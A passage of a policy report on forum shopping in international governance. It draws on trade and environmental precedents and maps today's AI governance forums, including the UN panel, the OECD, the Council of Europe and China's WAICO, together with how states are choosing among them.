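A Canadian arts leader quoted in The Canadian Encyclopedia's *WTO Rules Against Canada's Magazine Policy* warned that if the Americans could get around the exemption, "then it's open season", but the three NAFTA countries brought few disputes against each other at first. Gantz counted only eleven requests for consultations among them under NAFTA's general dispute procedure and five at the WTO by 1999. This fits Davis's suspicion that real opportunities for forum shopping are rare, although the count leaves out disputes that governments settled because they could foresee which forum the other side would use.

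The WTO's tribunals were not inclined to defer in later cases either. When the United States challenged a Mexican tax on soft drinks, Mexico argued that the tax was part of a larger sugar dispute that belonged under NAFTA. The WTO tribunals ruled for the United States in 2005 and 2006, and Mexico never got the NAFTA ruling it had asked for.

Canada tried to repair the exemption in two ways. With France, it led a campaign for a convention on cultural diversity at UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. States adopted the convention in 2005 over American opposition, but it leaves their obligations under other treaties unchanged. Canada did better when it renegotiated NAFTA with the United States and Mexico. Under the replacement agreement, disputes over retaliation against cultural measures go to the agreement's own tribunals instead of the WTO. This clause binds the two states most likely to complain,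 which the UNESCO convention could not do.

### Modified organisms and the 2006 ruling

The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 allows a country to refuse imports of living modified organisms even when the scientific evidence of harm is uncertain. The WTO's agreement on food safety and on plant and animal health generally requires a scientific risk assessment, with an exception for provisional measures. Many of the protocol's supporters wanted it to override that requirement, which makes it a reasonable example of strategic inconsistency. A group of large grain exporters, including the United States, Canada and Argentina, tried to prevent this during the negotiations.

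The same three countries took the European Communities (the EU's legal name at the WTO) to a WTO panel in 2003. The panel later found that the EU had in effect suspended all approvals of new modified crops from June 1999, before states had adopted the protocol. The protocol came into force only on 11 September 2003, thirteen days after the panel was set up.

The EU relied on Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires an interpreter to consider "any relevant rules of international law applicable in the relations between the parties" (quoted in *Fragmentation of International Law or "Systemic Integration" of Treaty Regimes*). The EU argued that the protocol and the biodiversity convention were relevant rules and that, because both refer to precaution when evidence is uncertain, the panel should read the WTO agreement in the light of precaution.

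The panel rejected the argument at the first step because, as *New Jewels Buried in 1000+ Pages GMO report* (2006) explains, it took "the parties" to mean all WTO members. A treaty therefore counts only if it binds every member. The United States had not joined either treaty, and Canada and Argentina had not ratified the protocol. Hardly any environmental treaty could pass this test if it were read literally, because Taiwan is a WTO member but cannot normally join UN treaties.

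According to *WTO and MEAs* (2007), the panel also said that when a WTO rule has more than one permissible meaning, a panel should choose the one that fits better with the other applicable rules. A treaty with universal membership could therefore influence how panels interpret WTO law. But a single holdout can prevent this by not joining, without having to argue that the treaty's content is wrong.

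The ruling was narrow. The panel mainly faulted the EU for delays in its own approval procedure. In the Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, campaigners emphasised that the panel had not questioned a country's right to regulate modified organisms or reject an application. Neither side appealed, and the WTO adopted the panel's report in November 2006.

The protocol failed as a defence, but European restrictions largely survived. Canada and Argentina settled with the EU in 2009 and 2010, and in 2015 the EU gave member states more freedom to ban the cultivation of modified crops. The EU's large market and hostile public opinion probably explain this better than the protocol does. A poorer importer could not count on either, and would have needed a treaty's protection more.

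### HFCs and the Asia-Pacific Partnership

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, replaced ozone-destroying chemicals that states had agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. HFCs do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Cihon and colleagues use them as an example of contradictory policies in a fragmented field, because the ozone treaty unintentionally encouraged a substitute that made climate change worse.

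The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 already included HFCs among the gases that rich countries had to limit, but it set no limits for developing countries, where demand for air conditioning was growing fastest. In 2009 the island states of Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controlling HFCs under the Montreal Protocol instead. The United States, Canada and Mexico soon made a similar proposal.

India, China and others objected that the gases did not deplete ozone and belonged in the climate talks. Their objection was partly about money and fairness, since the climate treaties put most of the burden on rich countries. China softened its position after its president met President Obama in 2013, and India later made its own proposal. In October 2016, seven years after the first proposal, states adopted the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol.

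The amendment requires countries to cut their production and consumption of HFCs against fixed baselines:

- Most rich countries had to begin in 2019 and reach a cut of 85 per cent by 2036.
- China and most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80 per cent by 2045.
- India and a small group of mostly hot countries have until 2028 to freeze it and until 2047 to reach 85 per cent.

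Unlike the climate talks, the ozone treaty already had a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, officials who knew the refrigeration industry, and power to restrict trade with non-parties. Chemical companies also had substitutes for hydrofluorocarbons to sell, and the subject was small enough for countries to agree on it without first settling who should pay for climate change as a whole. More than 160 parties have ratified the Kigali Amendment, including China, India and the United States.

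Kigali is the clearest success among these cases for people who want binding limits on a harmful activity, but it is less clear that fragmentation helped overall. Separating ozone policy from climate policy helped create the problem, and having a second forum then gave states a way to solve it. A single environmental organisation might have prevented the growth of HFCs, or might have left them in the same deadlock as carbon dioxide.

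The Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate took the opposite approach. The United States and Australia, which had refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, announced the partnership in 2005 with China, India, Japan and South Korea. Canada joined later. Governments and companies worked together on cleaner technology in industries such as steel, cement and power generation. Members had no emission targets and faced no penalties. The partnership was officially meant to complement Kyoto.

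According to Cihon and colleagues, some observers think the partnership helped climate governance because it bypassed the deadlock in the UN talks and drew commitments from countries that Kyoto did not bind. However, the commitments were voluntary, and it is hard to know which projects would have gone ahead anyway. In the terms of the five-state example, the partnership had wide coverage, since its members produced about half of the world's emissions, but a strictness close to zero. Its sponsors lost interest as governments changed, and it closed in 2011.

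### What carries over to AI

| Case | Forum left or bypassed | Forum chosen | Who moved, and why | Resulting rule | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPS | WIPO | Trade talks | US and allies, for stronger patents | Binding, with trade sanctions | Yes |
| Doha Declaration | None; the WTO stayed central | Health and human rights bodies, then the WTO | Developing states, for cheaper medicines | Agreed reading of TRIPS | Yes, but bilateral deals weakened it for some |
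| Bilateral deals | WTO | Individual trade agreements | US, for terms stricter than TRIPS | Binding on the partners | Mostly |
| ACTA | WIPO and WTO | New club | Mostly rich states, for stronger enforcement | Treaty that never took effect | No |
| Magazines | NAFTA | WTO | US, to avoid an exemption and set a precedent | Ruling against Canada, then a settlement | Yes, but Canada later closed part of the gap |
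| Cartagena Protocol | WTO | Biodiversity convention | Mainly importing states, to keep control of imports | Binding on parties only | Yes, but it did not protect the EU at the WTO |
| HFCs | Climate talks | Ozone treaty | Island states, then the US and others, to get cuts | Binding cuts | Yes, so far |
| Asia-Pacific Partnership | Kyoto Protocol | New club | US, Australia and partners, to avoid targets | Voluntary projects | No |

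Because these cases are famous, they are a poor guide to how often changing forums works, but they are more useful for identifying the conditions under which it works. The United States supported both of the strong global rules in the table, TRIPS and the HFC cuts. It made refusing TRIPS costly for other countries, while rich countries helped pay for others to accept the HFC cuts. Either method could work for an AI rule that a powerful state wants other countries to follow. But many proposed red lines would require powerful states to restrain themselves, and a campaign of weaker states cannot threaten them with trade sanctions as the United States did under Special 301.

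The problem of holdouts should be almost the same for AI. If a small group of states agreed to prohibit a type of AI system and then restricted imports of products built on it, a state outside the group could complain at the WTO. Under the 2006 panel's reasoning, the group could not rely on its treaty to interpret WTO rules. It would have to defend the restriction under the existing exceptions in WTO law.

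The number of capable actors depends on which red line states have in mind. Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI systems, just as a limited number of chemical companies make HFCs, so an agreement among a few governments could cover most of the activity. Such an agreement would not help much with a ban on AI for mass surveillance, which any government with ordinary equipment could break. It would also help less once a developer published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because others could then run and alter the model without the developer.

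A larger difference is how fast AI changes relative to treaty negotiations. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, while the trade round that produced TRIPS took 91 months and involved 125 parties. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. HFCs had the same effect on the climate at the end of their seven-year negotiation as at the beginning, but a limit based on the abilities of current AI systems could be out of date before enough states ratified it. A ban on letting AI systems decide whether to launch nuclear weapons would stay relevant longer because it does not depend on how capable the systems are.

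Compliance is also harder to verify for AI than for HFCs. HFCs come from factories and cross borders in containers, and scientists can measure them in the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of a banned ozone-depleting gas were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China, after which emissions fell. Large data centres are also visible, but an inspector cannot tell from the building what developers are training inside it. Moving a trained model across a border is closer to Time Warner's satellite transmission, which Canada's import ban failed to stop, than to a shipment of gas.

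Private companies would matter in AI at least as much as they did in these cases, but they might not support an agreement. Drug and software companies wanted TRIPS, and American negotiators relied on their expertise and estimates of their losses. The chemical companies that backed Kigali expected to sell the replacements for HFCs. A company that has to stop developing a self-improving AI system may have no replacement to sell, and it also holds most of the evidence that an inspector would need. AI companies can also be selective about forums. Cihon and colleagues observed in 2020 that leading firms had joined an OECD expert group on AI but seemed to give less priority to the UN's Internet Governance Forum. If companies still behave this way, states that propose a red line at the UN may get broader membership but less of the technical information they need to write it.

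## Which AI forums overlap, and how do their rules differ?

When the United States wanted stronger patent rules in the 1980s, its main choice was between WIPO and the trade talks. A government that wants to prohibit a use of AI has many more forums to choose from, but few can adopt binding rules.

### More than a hundred institutions

In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Tallberg, Erman and colleagues thought AI governance qualified as a regime complex. Jonas Tallberg, Johannes Geith and Magnus Lundgren then mapped it systematically in *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to Guey, Bougault and colleagues, in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), the 2025 study coded more than a hundred institutions and found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour.

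In *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, Geith measures the complex of AI institutions from 2015 to 2024 by its scale, diversity, density and hierarchy. These are, roughly, how many institutions there are, how much they differ in kind, how closely they overlap, and whether any has authority over the others.

Some of these institutions have more influence than others, even though there is no hierarchy among them. The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019, and the G20 drew its own principles from them (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024). The OECD is therefore close to being a focal institution for general principles, but no forum has that position for prohibitions.

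The concentration of AI forums in Europe favours governments that already have large missions there. The OECD and UNESCO are in Paris, the Council of Europe is in Strasbourg, and diplomats discuss weapons and technical standards in Geneva. When a UN advisory body compared seven AI initiatives in 2024, it found that 118 countries had taken part in none of them and only the G7 members had taken part in all seven.

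The weak division of labour among forums matters most for forum shopping. No single forum is clearly responsible for general rules on trustworthy AI, and the OECD, UNESCO, the G7, the G20 and the Council of Europe have all produced some. A state that dislikes the wording in one of these forums can plausibly take the subject to another.

The total overstates the choice of forums, however, because it counts an expert network the same as a treaty. Geith (2026), in *The AI governance regime complex*, also describes the institutions as nascent and only partially overlapping. The seed treaties contradicted each other because each contained definite legal rights. Most AI texts are too general and too legally weak to conflict in this way, so a state can usually accept several at once.

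### Who writes the text and who joins later

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the forums by whether they existed before they took up AI and by whether outsiders can join. NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) mostly keep their AI commitments to their own members. The economic clubs are more open to outsiders. In 2024 the OECD's AI recommendation had 47 adherents, nine of them from outside the organisation. The G7 began the Hiroshima process on advanced AI in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and 54 states and the European Union now belong to the process's group of friends.

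A state outside the G7 that endorses the Hiroshima principles accepts a text that the G7 has already finished drafting. In Natorski's account, a few like-minded countries typically start an AI initiative and then add partners. The founders can therefore choose the wording, and later endorsements make it look widely accepted.

A forum's founders can also propose a text in a larger forum. The Netherlands and South Korea, which led a series of summits on military AI, later introduced a UN General Assembly resolution on the same subject.

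Companies and campaigners take part in most of these forums, but governments control the final text. When states negotiated the Council of Europe's AI treaty, they excluded observers from the most sensitive stage at the request of the United States, which did not want to reveal states' positions. An official told Natorski in an interview that the South Korean chair steered the OECD talks towards a text the United States could accept. Even a small forum may therefore reflect the preferences of its most important reluctant member.

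Overlap between forums can shrink. Canada and France led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, outside the OECD's AI work. It expanded to 29 members, but uncertain funding and an unclear mandate hampered it, and in 2024 its members decided to integrate it more closely with the OECD.

### Measuring what the institutions are for

The mapping by Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg describes how institutions relate to each other, but not what they value. In June 2026, Guey and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to map those values as well. They focused mainly on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025, and coded fourteen other instruments and institutions for comparison.

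The study recorded how each case admits members. Some require shared values or a certain capability level, some accept only countries from one region, and others are open to every state. The study also gave each case up to five points for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

To measure what each institution emphasises, they scored its founding text or statement of purpose on several principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. Five of these scores go into an orientation index:

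orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The lowest possible result is −2, and the EU's AI Act is the only case that has it. A text can reach −2 in only one way, by scoring 0 on each of the first three principles and 1 on both of the others:

(0 + 0 + 0) − (1 + 1) = −2

All eight Western or like-minded cases score below zero, from −0.5 for the 2024 Seoul summit declaration to −2 for the AI Act. The other seven score zero or higher. The UN's new bodies and ASEAN's guide score 0, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics scores +1, and WAICO and the BRICS statement score +2. Of the fifteen cases, only WAICO and an earlier Chinese initiative from 2023 combine universal membership with a clear emphasis on sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues conclude that a second pole is forming in AI governance.

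The formula makes this division look somewhat sharper than it is. It adds three principles and subtracts two, so the scale runs from −2 to +3. A text that fully emphasised all five would score +1, as UNESCO's recommendation does, and would appear to lean towards sovereignty and development. Averaging each side before subtracting would remove this bias.

Combining rights and safety in a single index is a bigger problem for red lines, because the index cannot show when a government would accept one ban but reject another. China's 2025 action plan on AI governance includes safety, controllability and respect for sovereignty among its principles. A government with those priorities might accept a ban on AI systems that copy themselves but reject a ban on mass surveillance.

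Guey and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They chose prominent cases from each group instead of drawing a sample, and they have not yet tested whether different coders would give the same scores. They also compare WAICO's founding statement, a kind of text that can promise openness to everyone, with negotiated laws such as the AI Act, whose negotiators have to decide who must do what. WAICO scored only one of the five points for formal organisation, and its voting rules and budget were still undefined.

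The index scores texts rather than countries. China supported a text that scores −1, the declaration of the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and then proposed an organisation that scores +2. Some states support texts at both poles, so they can use whichever text suits them in a particular negotiation.

### Do the texts diverge as much as the institutions?

A larger University of Cambridge study found much more agreement. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turobov (2026) reports on 1,041 policy documents from the UN, the OECD, the WTO, NATO, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. These bodies had similar priorities, including accountability for automated decisions, data protection, help for workers, and uses of AI in health and climate policy, but differed mainly over how to achieve them. The study had started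 from the expectation that rivalry between the United States and China would have pushed the bodies apart.

The documents come from two collections. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2026) gathered the first for *Moving beyond competition*, with 714 documents published between 2016 and March 2024. They used ChatGPT to help identify themes, reviewed the results by hand, and mapped the connections between themes. *Pragmatic Pluralism* (Turobov, 2026) covers the other 327 documents, which come from APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. This collection ends in 2024.

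More than a third of the documents are from the OECD and only 6 per cent are from the UN. The study leaves out the G7 and the Council of Europe, and it ends before China proposed WAICO. It is therefore better evidence of what international officials write about than of what states would now accept.

Transparency is Turobov's main example of different methods with the same aim. APEC members emphasise human officials who decide in advance whether an AI system is appropriate. ASEAN emphasises telling people when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in the local context, and the G20 relies on common principles that each country can implement in its own way. Turobov argues that under all four approaches the people affected can examine, contest and correct the decision.

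If a bank's AI system rejects a loan application under the APEC approach, an official may have approved the system months earlier without the applicant ever learning that the bank used AI. Under the ASEAN approach, the applicant knows about the AI but may have nobody to appeal to. But Natorski points out that ASEAN's guidelines do not override national law, so whether the applicant is told depends on the country.

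The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because Turobov looks for recurring subjects while Guey and colleagues measure how strongly a founding text emphasises each principle. Two organisations can both discuss safety and development and still disagree about which should come first. Turobov treats the African Union and the OECD as part of the convergence, but Guey and colleagues place them 2.5 points apart on an orientation scale that spans five points.

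The texts overlap more than the institutions do in the subjects they cover, but they differ in emphasis and in the means they prescribe. A 2026 commentary from George Mason University describes clusters of similar AI policies that do not follow the rivalry between great powers, with Spain's thinking close to that of Latin American governments.

### Why the same words can hide disagreement

Some of the shared language results from copying. The G20's principles came from the OECD's, so the two texts do not count as separate judgements. Turobov thinks the bodies arrived at similar priorities independently, which would make the agreement more durable, but also describes the OECD's principles as a baseline that the G20 endorsed.

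Governments may also agree on a word because it is vague. In a 2019 review cited by Guey and colleagues, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena examined 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found that apparent agreement on a few principles concealed wide disagreement over their meaning and application. A clause that leaves implementation to each country has a similar effect. The G7's Hiroshima principles, for example, allow jurisdictions to implement them in different ways.

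In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one proposed by the United States and the other by China. Natorski found that the early sponsors of the American resolution were mainly developed countries, while those of the Chinese resolution were mostly developing countries. Two groups of friends then formed, one led by the United States and Morocco and the other by China and Zambia. Almost any count of texts would record the two adoptions as agreement, despite these differences in support.

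Documents from the same organisation can also have very different authority. Turobov and colleagues attribute to the UN a statement that weapons able to kill without human involvement are "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be prohibited by international law". Secretary-General António Guterres made that statement. Member states have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014, and he cannot commit them to a ban.

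UNESCO's recommendation is a harder case because states negotiated it themselves. UNESCO's members, including China, adopted it in 2021. It says that governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, wording that is close to a red line. But the recommendation is not binding and doesn't define mass surveillance precisely enough for an inspector to identify a breach. Natorski reports that Russia and Iran resisted the text during negotiations and defended national control over AI rules. Its adoption shows that such governments can accept a prohibition in a non-binding text, but it is much weaker evidence that they would accept one in a treaty.

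### What each forum could adopt

The main forums differ most in who takes part, how many participants can block a decision, and what happens after they adopt a text. The table describes each forum's general powers, not how likely members are to use them.

| Forum | Members | Decision rule | Legal force | Could it adopt a prohibition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Majority vote; two thirds on important questions | Resolutions on AI are recommendations | It could call for one, or adopt a treaty text for states to ratify |
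| UN Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Dialogue open to all UN members; Panel of 40 experts | No power to make rules | None; summaries and scientific reports | No |
| UN convention on certain conventional weapons | More than 120 states, including the US, China and Russia | Consensus in practice | Protocols bind the states that accept them | Yes, for conventional weapons |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; others can join its AI treaty | Ministers can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | Yes, but the present treaty excludes national defence |
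| OECD | 38 members in 2024; others can adhere to its AI recommendation | Agreement of all members, though they may abstain | The AI recommendation is not binding; a formal Decision would be | Yes, for its members |
| G7 | Seven countries, with the EU taking part | Consensus | Political commitment | Only as a joint promise |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | Political commitment | Only as a joint promise |
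| AI summit series | Changes with each host's invitations | Each government decides whether to endorse | Political commitment | Only as a promise by those that endorse it |
| WAICO | Any sovereign state, as proposed | Undefined as of June 2026 | Undefined as of June 2026 | Unclear |
| US-China talks | Two governments | Both must agree | Whatever they choose | Yes, for themselves |

None of these forums combines near-universal membership, majority voting and binding force. The General Assembly has the first two. A large majority there could pass a resolution calling for a ban on mass surveillance over the objections of a few states, but those states could ignore it. The Assembly can go further by adopting a treaty text, as it did with the Genocide Convention in 1948, but a treaty binds only the states that join. The United States took forty years to ratify that convention.

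The members of the convention on conventional weapons include the main military powers, and they have used it to make binding rules, such as a 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons. But a single objector can block a new protocol. The convention's subject is also narrow, so it could not adopt a limit on a civilian company's research.

The Council of Europe comes closest to a general-purpose forum for binding AI rules. All of its members helped draft its treaty, as did six non-members and observers including the United States and Japan. The treaty could therefore reach well beyond Europe, although China did not take part in the drafting. It requires each party to consider whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it regards as incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could comply by considering a ban on mass surveillance and deciding against it.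 A common prohibition would need a further agreement.

In 1973 the OECD's members adopted a binding Decision that restricted the use of PCBs, toxic chemicals then common in electrical equipment. The same procedure could in principle produce a rule on AI, but every member would have to accept the rule or abstain, and it would not bind China.

A rule between just the United States and China could cover much of advanced AI development. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their political statement had no inspection system and did not include other nuclear powers, though those countries could repeat the wording in another forum.

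The summits are flexible because no government can veto a declaration for the rest. More than 60 countries endorsed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025 even though the United States and Britain refused. Governments could adopt a red line the same way, keeping its text intact, but it would not cover the United States, which has many of the most advanced developers. This is the same choice as in the five-state example, except that the club's text would not be binding either.

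The UN Security Council, which is not in the table, could bind every UN member to AI rules without waiting for ratification if it identified a threat to international peace. In 2004, it used this power to require all states to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. However, any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can veto such a decision. They could use the Council to restrict other states, but it is a poor forum for a rule that one of them doesn't want to follow.

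### What the UN's new bodies may do

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The resolution gives them a much smaller task than regulating AI globally, and confines both to non-military uses of AI.

The Panel consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may have the same nationality or affiliation. The Panel assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and produces an annual summary report that may be relevant to policy but may not prescribe policy.

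For a proposed ban on self-copying AI systems, the Panel could review experiments in which systems copied themselves, explain how researchers define the behaviour, judge how reliable the tests are, and report that experts disagree. It could not tell governments to adopt the ban. It also has no power to inspect laboratories or make companies hand over models, so its evidence would depend heavily on what developers and outside researchers choose to publish.

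Governments and other participants meet annually at the Dialogue to discuss AI governance and exchange experience. The resolution set the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, summarise the discussion and may help governments find common priorities, but the Dialogue cannot make those priorities binding.

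These limits affect each red line differently. Mass surveillance by a civilian police force and self-improving commercial systems fall within the two bodies' remit, so supporters of a ban on either can use the bodies to gather evidence and find allies before going to a forum that can adopt one. AI control of nuclear launches is a military matter, so supporters of a ban have to start elsewhere. Governments that want to delay a rule can also use the new bodies, by asking everyone to wait for the Panel's next report or proposing another year of discussion in the Dialogue, and still appear to support international cooperation on AI.

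## Are states already forum shopping over AI?

A government is forum shopping only if it chooses, founds, opposes or leaves a forum because of the rules it expects that forum to produce. The large number of AI forums makes this possible, but a government may also attend several because others invited it, or leave one because of the cost or a quarrel unrelated to AI.

The American campaign on patents would pass this test easily, because the United States failed to get stronger rules in WIPO and then pursued them in the trade talks. AI governance is too recent to offer many records like that, so it helps to grade the evidence:

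- Evidence is strong if the state itself gives the expected rules as its reason, or if it takes a proposal that failed in one forum to another.
- It is moderate if forum shopping explains the state's conduct better than habit, cost or prestige does.
- It is weak if those other explanations work equally well.

A state that opposes an AI rule in every forum is not forum shopping either, since moving the talks would not change its position. The grades below cover conduct up to early December 2026.

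| State or group | Conduct | Evidence that expected rules drove it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed the UN's new AI bodies | Strong |
| United States | Made AI agreements with single countries and small groups | Moderate |
| China | Founded WAICO | Moderate |
| Russia | Took an AI resolution to the UN General Assembly | Weak |
| Britain | Plans to seek AI principles through the G20 | Weak |
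| EU and middle powers | Work through several forums at once | Weak |
| Sponsors of AI proposals in the UN Human Rights Council | Brought competing texts to the same forum | None yet |

### The terms of China's new organisation

China proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, and for almost a year no other country formally announced that it would join, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports 38 founding members by November.

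The agreement has been signed but enters into force only after three ratifications, according to Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer at the University of the Aegean. China provided the first in November, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). WAICO may still start work before the Council of Europe's AI treaty takes effect. That treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and Magliveras found in August 2026 that no state had ratified it.

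The agreement supplies the voting rules that were missing a month before the signing. A Council of all the members makes decisions, and two thirds of them must be present. If they can't reach consensus, two thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision, and no member, including China, has a veto. With 38 members, the Council could meet with 26 present, and 18 of those, fewer than half of the membership, could adopt a decision.

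If only three states ratified, two could hold a WAICO meeting, and one vote would be enough to pass a decision if the other member abstained (assuming that abstentions do not count as votes). Magliveras warns that with so few members, WAICO would be little more than a bilateral arrangement.

On paper, WAICO's two-thirds vote makes it better suited to adopting a disputed red line than a consensus forum such as the G20. But the agreement covers only civilian AI, so a ban on letting AI systems launch nuclear weapons would fall outside it. Its safety provision sets a general aim for members to address AI risks together and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy. The purposes and functions that Magliveras lists include no prohibitions, limits on capabilities or system of inspection.

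It is also uncertain whether the Council's decisions would bind anyone. Magliveras thinks WAICO could adopt binding principles without a further treaty. But the functions in the agreement are softer, such as aligning national strategies, building consensus and sharing good practice, so a member that disliked a decision could argue that it was only advice. China is the only founding member with developers close to the frontier, so a WAICO limit on what advanced systems can do would apply mainly to Chinese companies and would not cover American ones.

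### Is WAICO a rival to existing forums?

Chinese officials called the proposed World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) a "useful supplement" to the UN, which they describe as the main channel for AI governance, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, adds that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter. That is weak evidence on whether China is forum shopping, because almost any organisation can promise the same, and NATO's founding treaty also affirms the Charter.

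UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping had proposed in 2023, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The remark is friendly, but it places WAICO within Chinese policy and leaves its relationship to the UN open. Less than two weeks earlier, Guterres had opened the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance by warning that a patchwork of incompatible rules "protects no one", as Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) reports.

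The agreement itself is better evidence of deference, because it includes convergence with the UN process among WAICO's functions. But convergence could also mean the UN moving toward WAICO. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, expects China to build agreement inside WAICO and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN. If so, WAICO would act as a caucus, where members settle their position before a larger meeting, and China would have no reason to weaken the UN. Thirty-eight votes would help in an Assembly of 193, though they are far from a majority.

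*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, includes two conflicting views of China's purpose for the organization (WAICO). Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, sees WAICO as a parallel institution that will make China's approach to AI look normal and compete with Europe's rights-based approach. Caster points out that China already prefers UN processes run by governments to the Internet Governance Forum, where companies and campaigners have a larger role. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thinks WAICO looks mostly like a way to group training and technology projects that China was already running with individual countries.

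Blablová's explanation fits the members' interests well. China has offered some 5,000 training places through cooperation centres, and its open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are cheap to run, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). A government could join for these benefits without caring much about the wording of a principle. It also would not have to leave other institutions. Brazil adheres to the OECD's AI principles, and Serbia hosted the Global Partnership on AI's summit in December 2024.

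But a wish to provide training does not explain why China needed a new treaty organisation, since it already co-chaired a UN group of friends on that subject with Zambia. WAICO adds a permanent secretariat in Shanghai, a mandate to coordinate rules and technical standards, and a founding text that leans towards sovereignty and development, as the coding by Guey and colleagues showed. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said in 2025 that the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. These features suggest that China expected to get more of its preferred rules through WAICO, although prestige may have mattered too.

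Morse and Keohane expect a coalition to create a competing regime when it cannot get its way in existing forums. WAICO does not clearly fit this pattern, because China could get its way at the UN, where the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI without a vote in 2024. The forums where China lacked influence were the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe, none of which it belonged to. WAICO would become a much clearer case if its guidelines contradicted OECD principles or if China brought it a text that other governments had rejected.

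### The United States turns against the UN's AI bodies

In March 2024 the United States proposed a UN General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus (Sullivan, 2024, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

Less than two years later, the United States reversed its position. In February 2026 it voted against appointing the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel, and its delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. The vote was 117 to 2, according to the UN record, with Paraguay the only other opponent and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Republic, noted that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The United States opposed the panel even though the panel can only summarise research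 and cannot regulate anyone.

In July 2025 the White House complained in *America's AI Action Plan* that too many efforts in the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and other bodies promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or reflected Chinese influence. That September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. This is the most direct evidence of forum shopping over AI, because a government named the forums and objected to them because of the rules it expected them to produce.

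General hostility to international organisations is a possible alternative explanation. Basu notes that the administration began 2026 by leaving several of them, including the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights on the internet. It is also leaving UNESCO, but its stated reasons were Palestinian membership and UNESCO's social and development agenda, so UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics probably had little to do with the decision.

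Hostility to the UN does not fully explain the American position on AI, however. In late 2025 the United States joined the consensus on a UN resolution about cybersecurity, a neighbouring subject, while it opposed the UN process on AI. It asked mainly that the new permanent cybersecurity forum not add exorbitant costs, according to the United States' *Explanation of vote*. The Assembly's membership and voting rules had not changed since 2024, but the forum's value to the United States had changed because American preferences had.

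### Where else the United States goes

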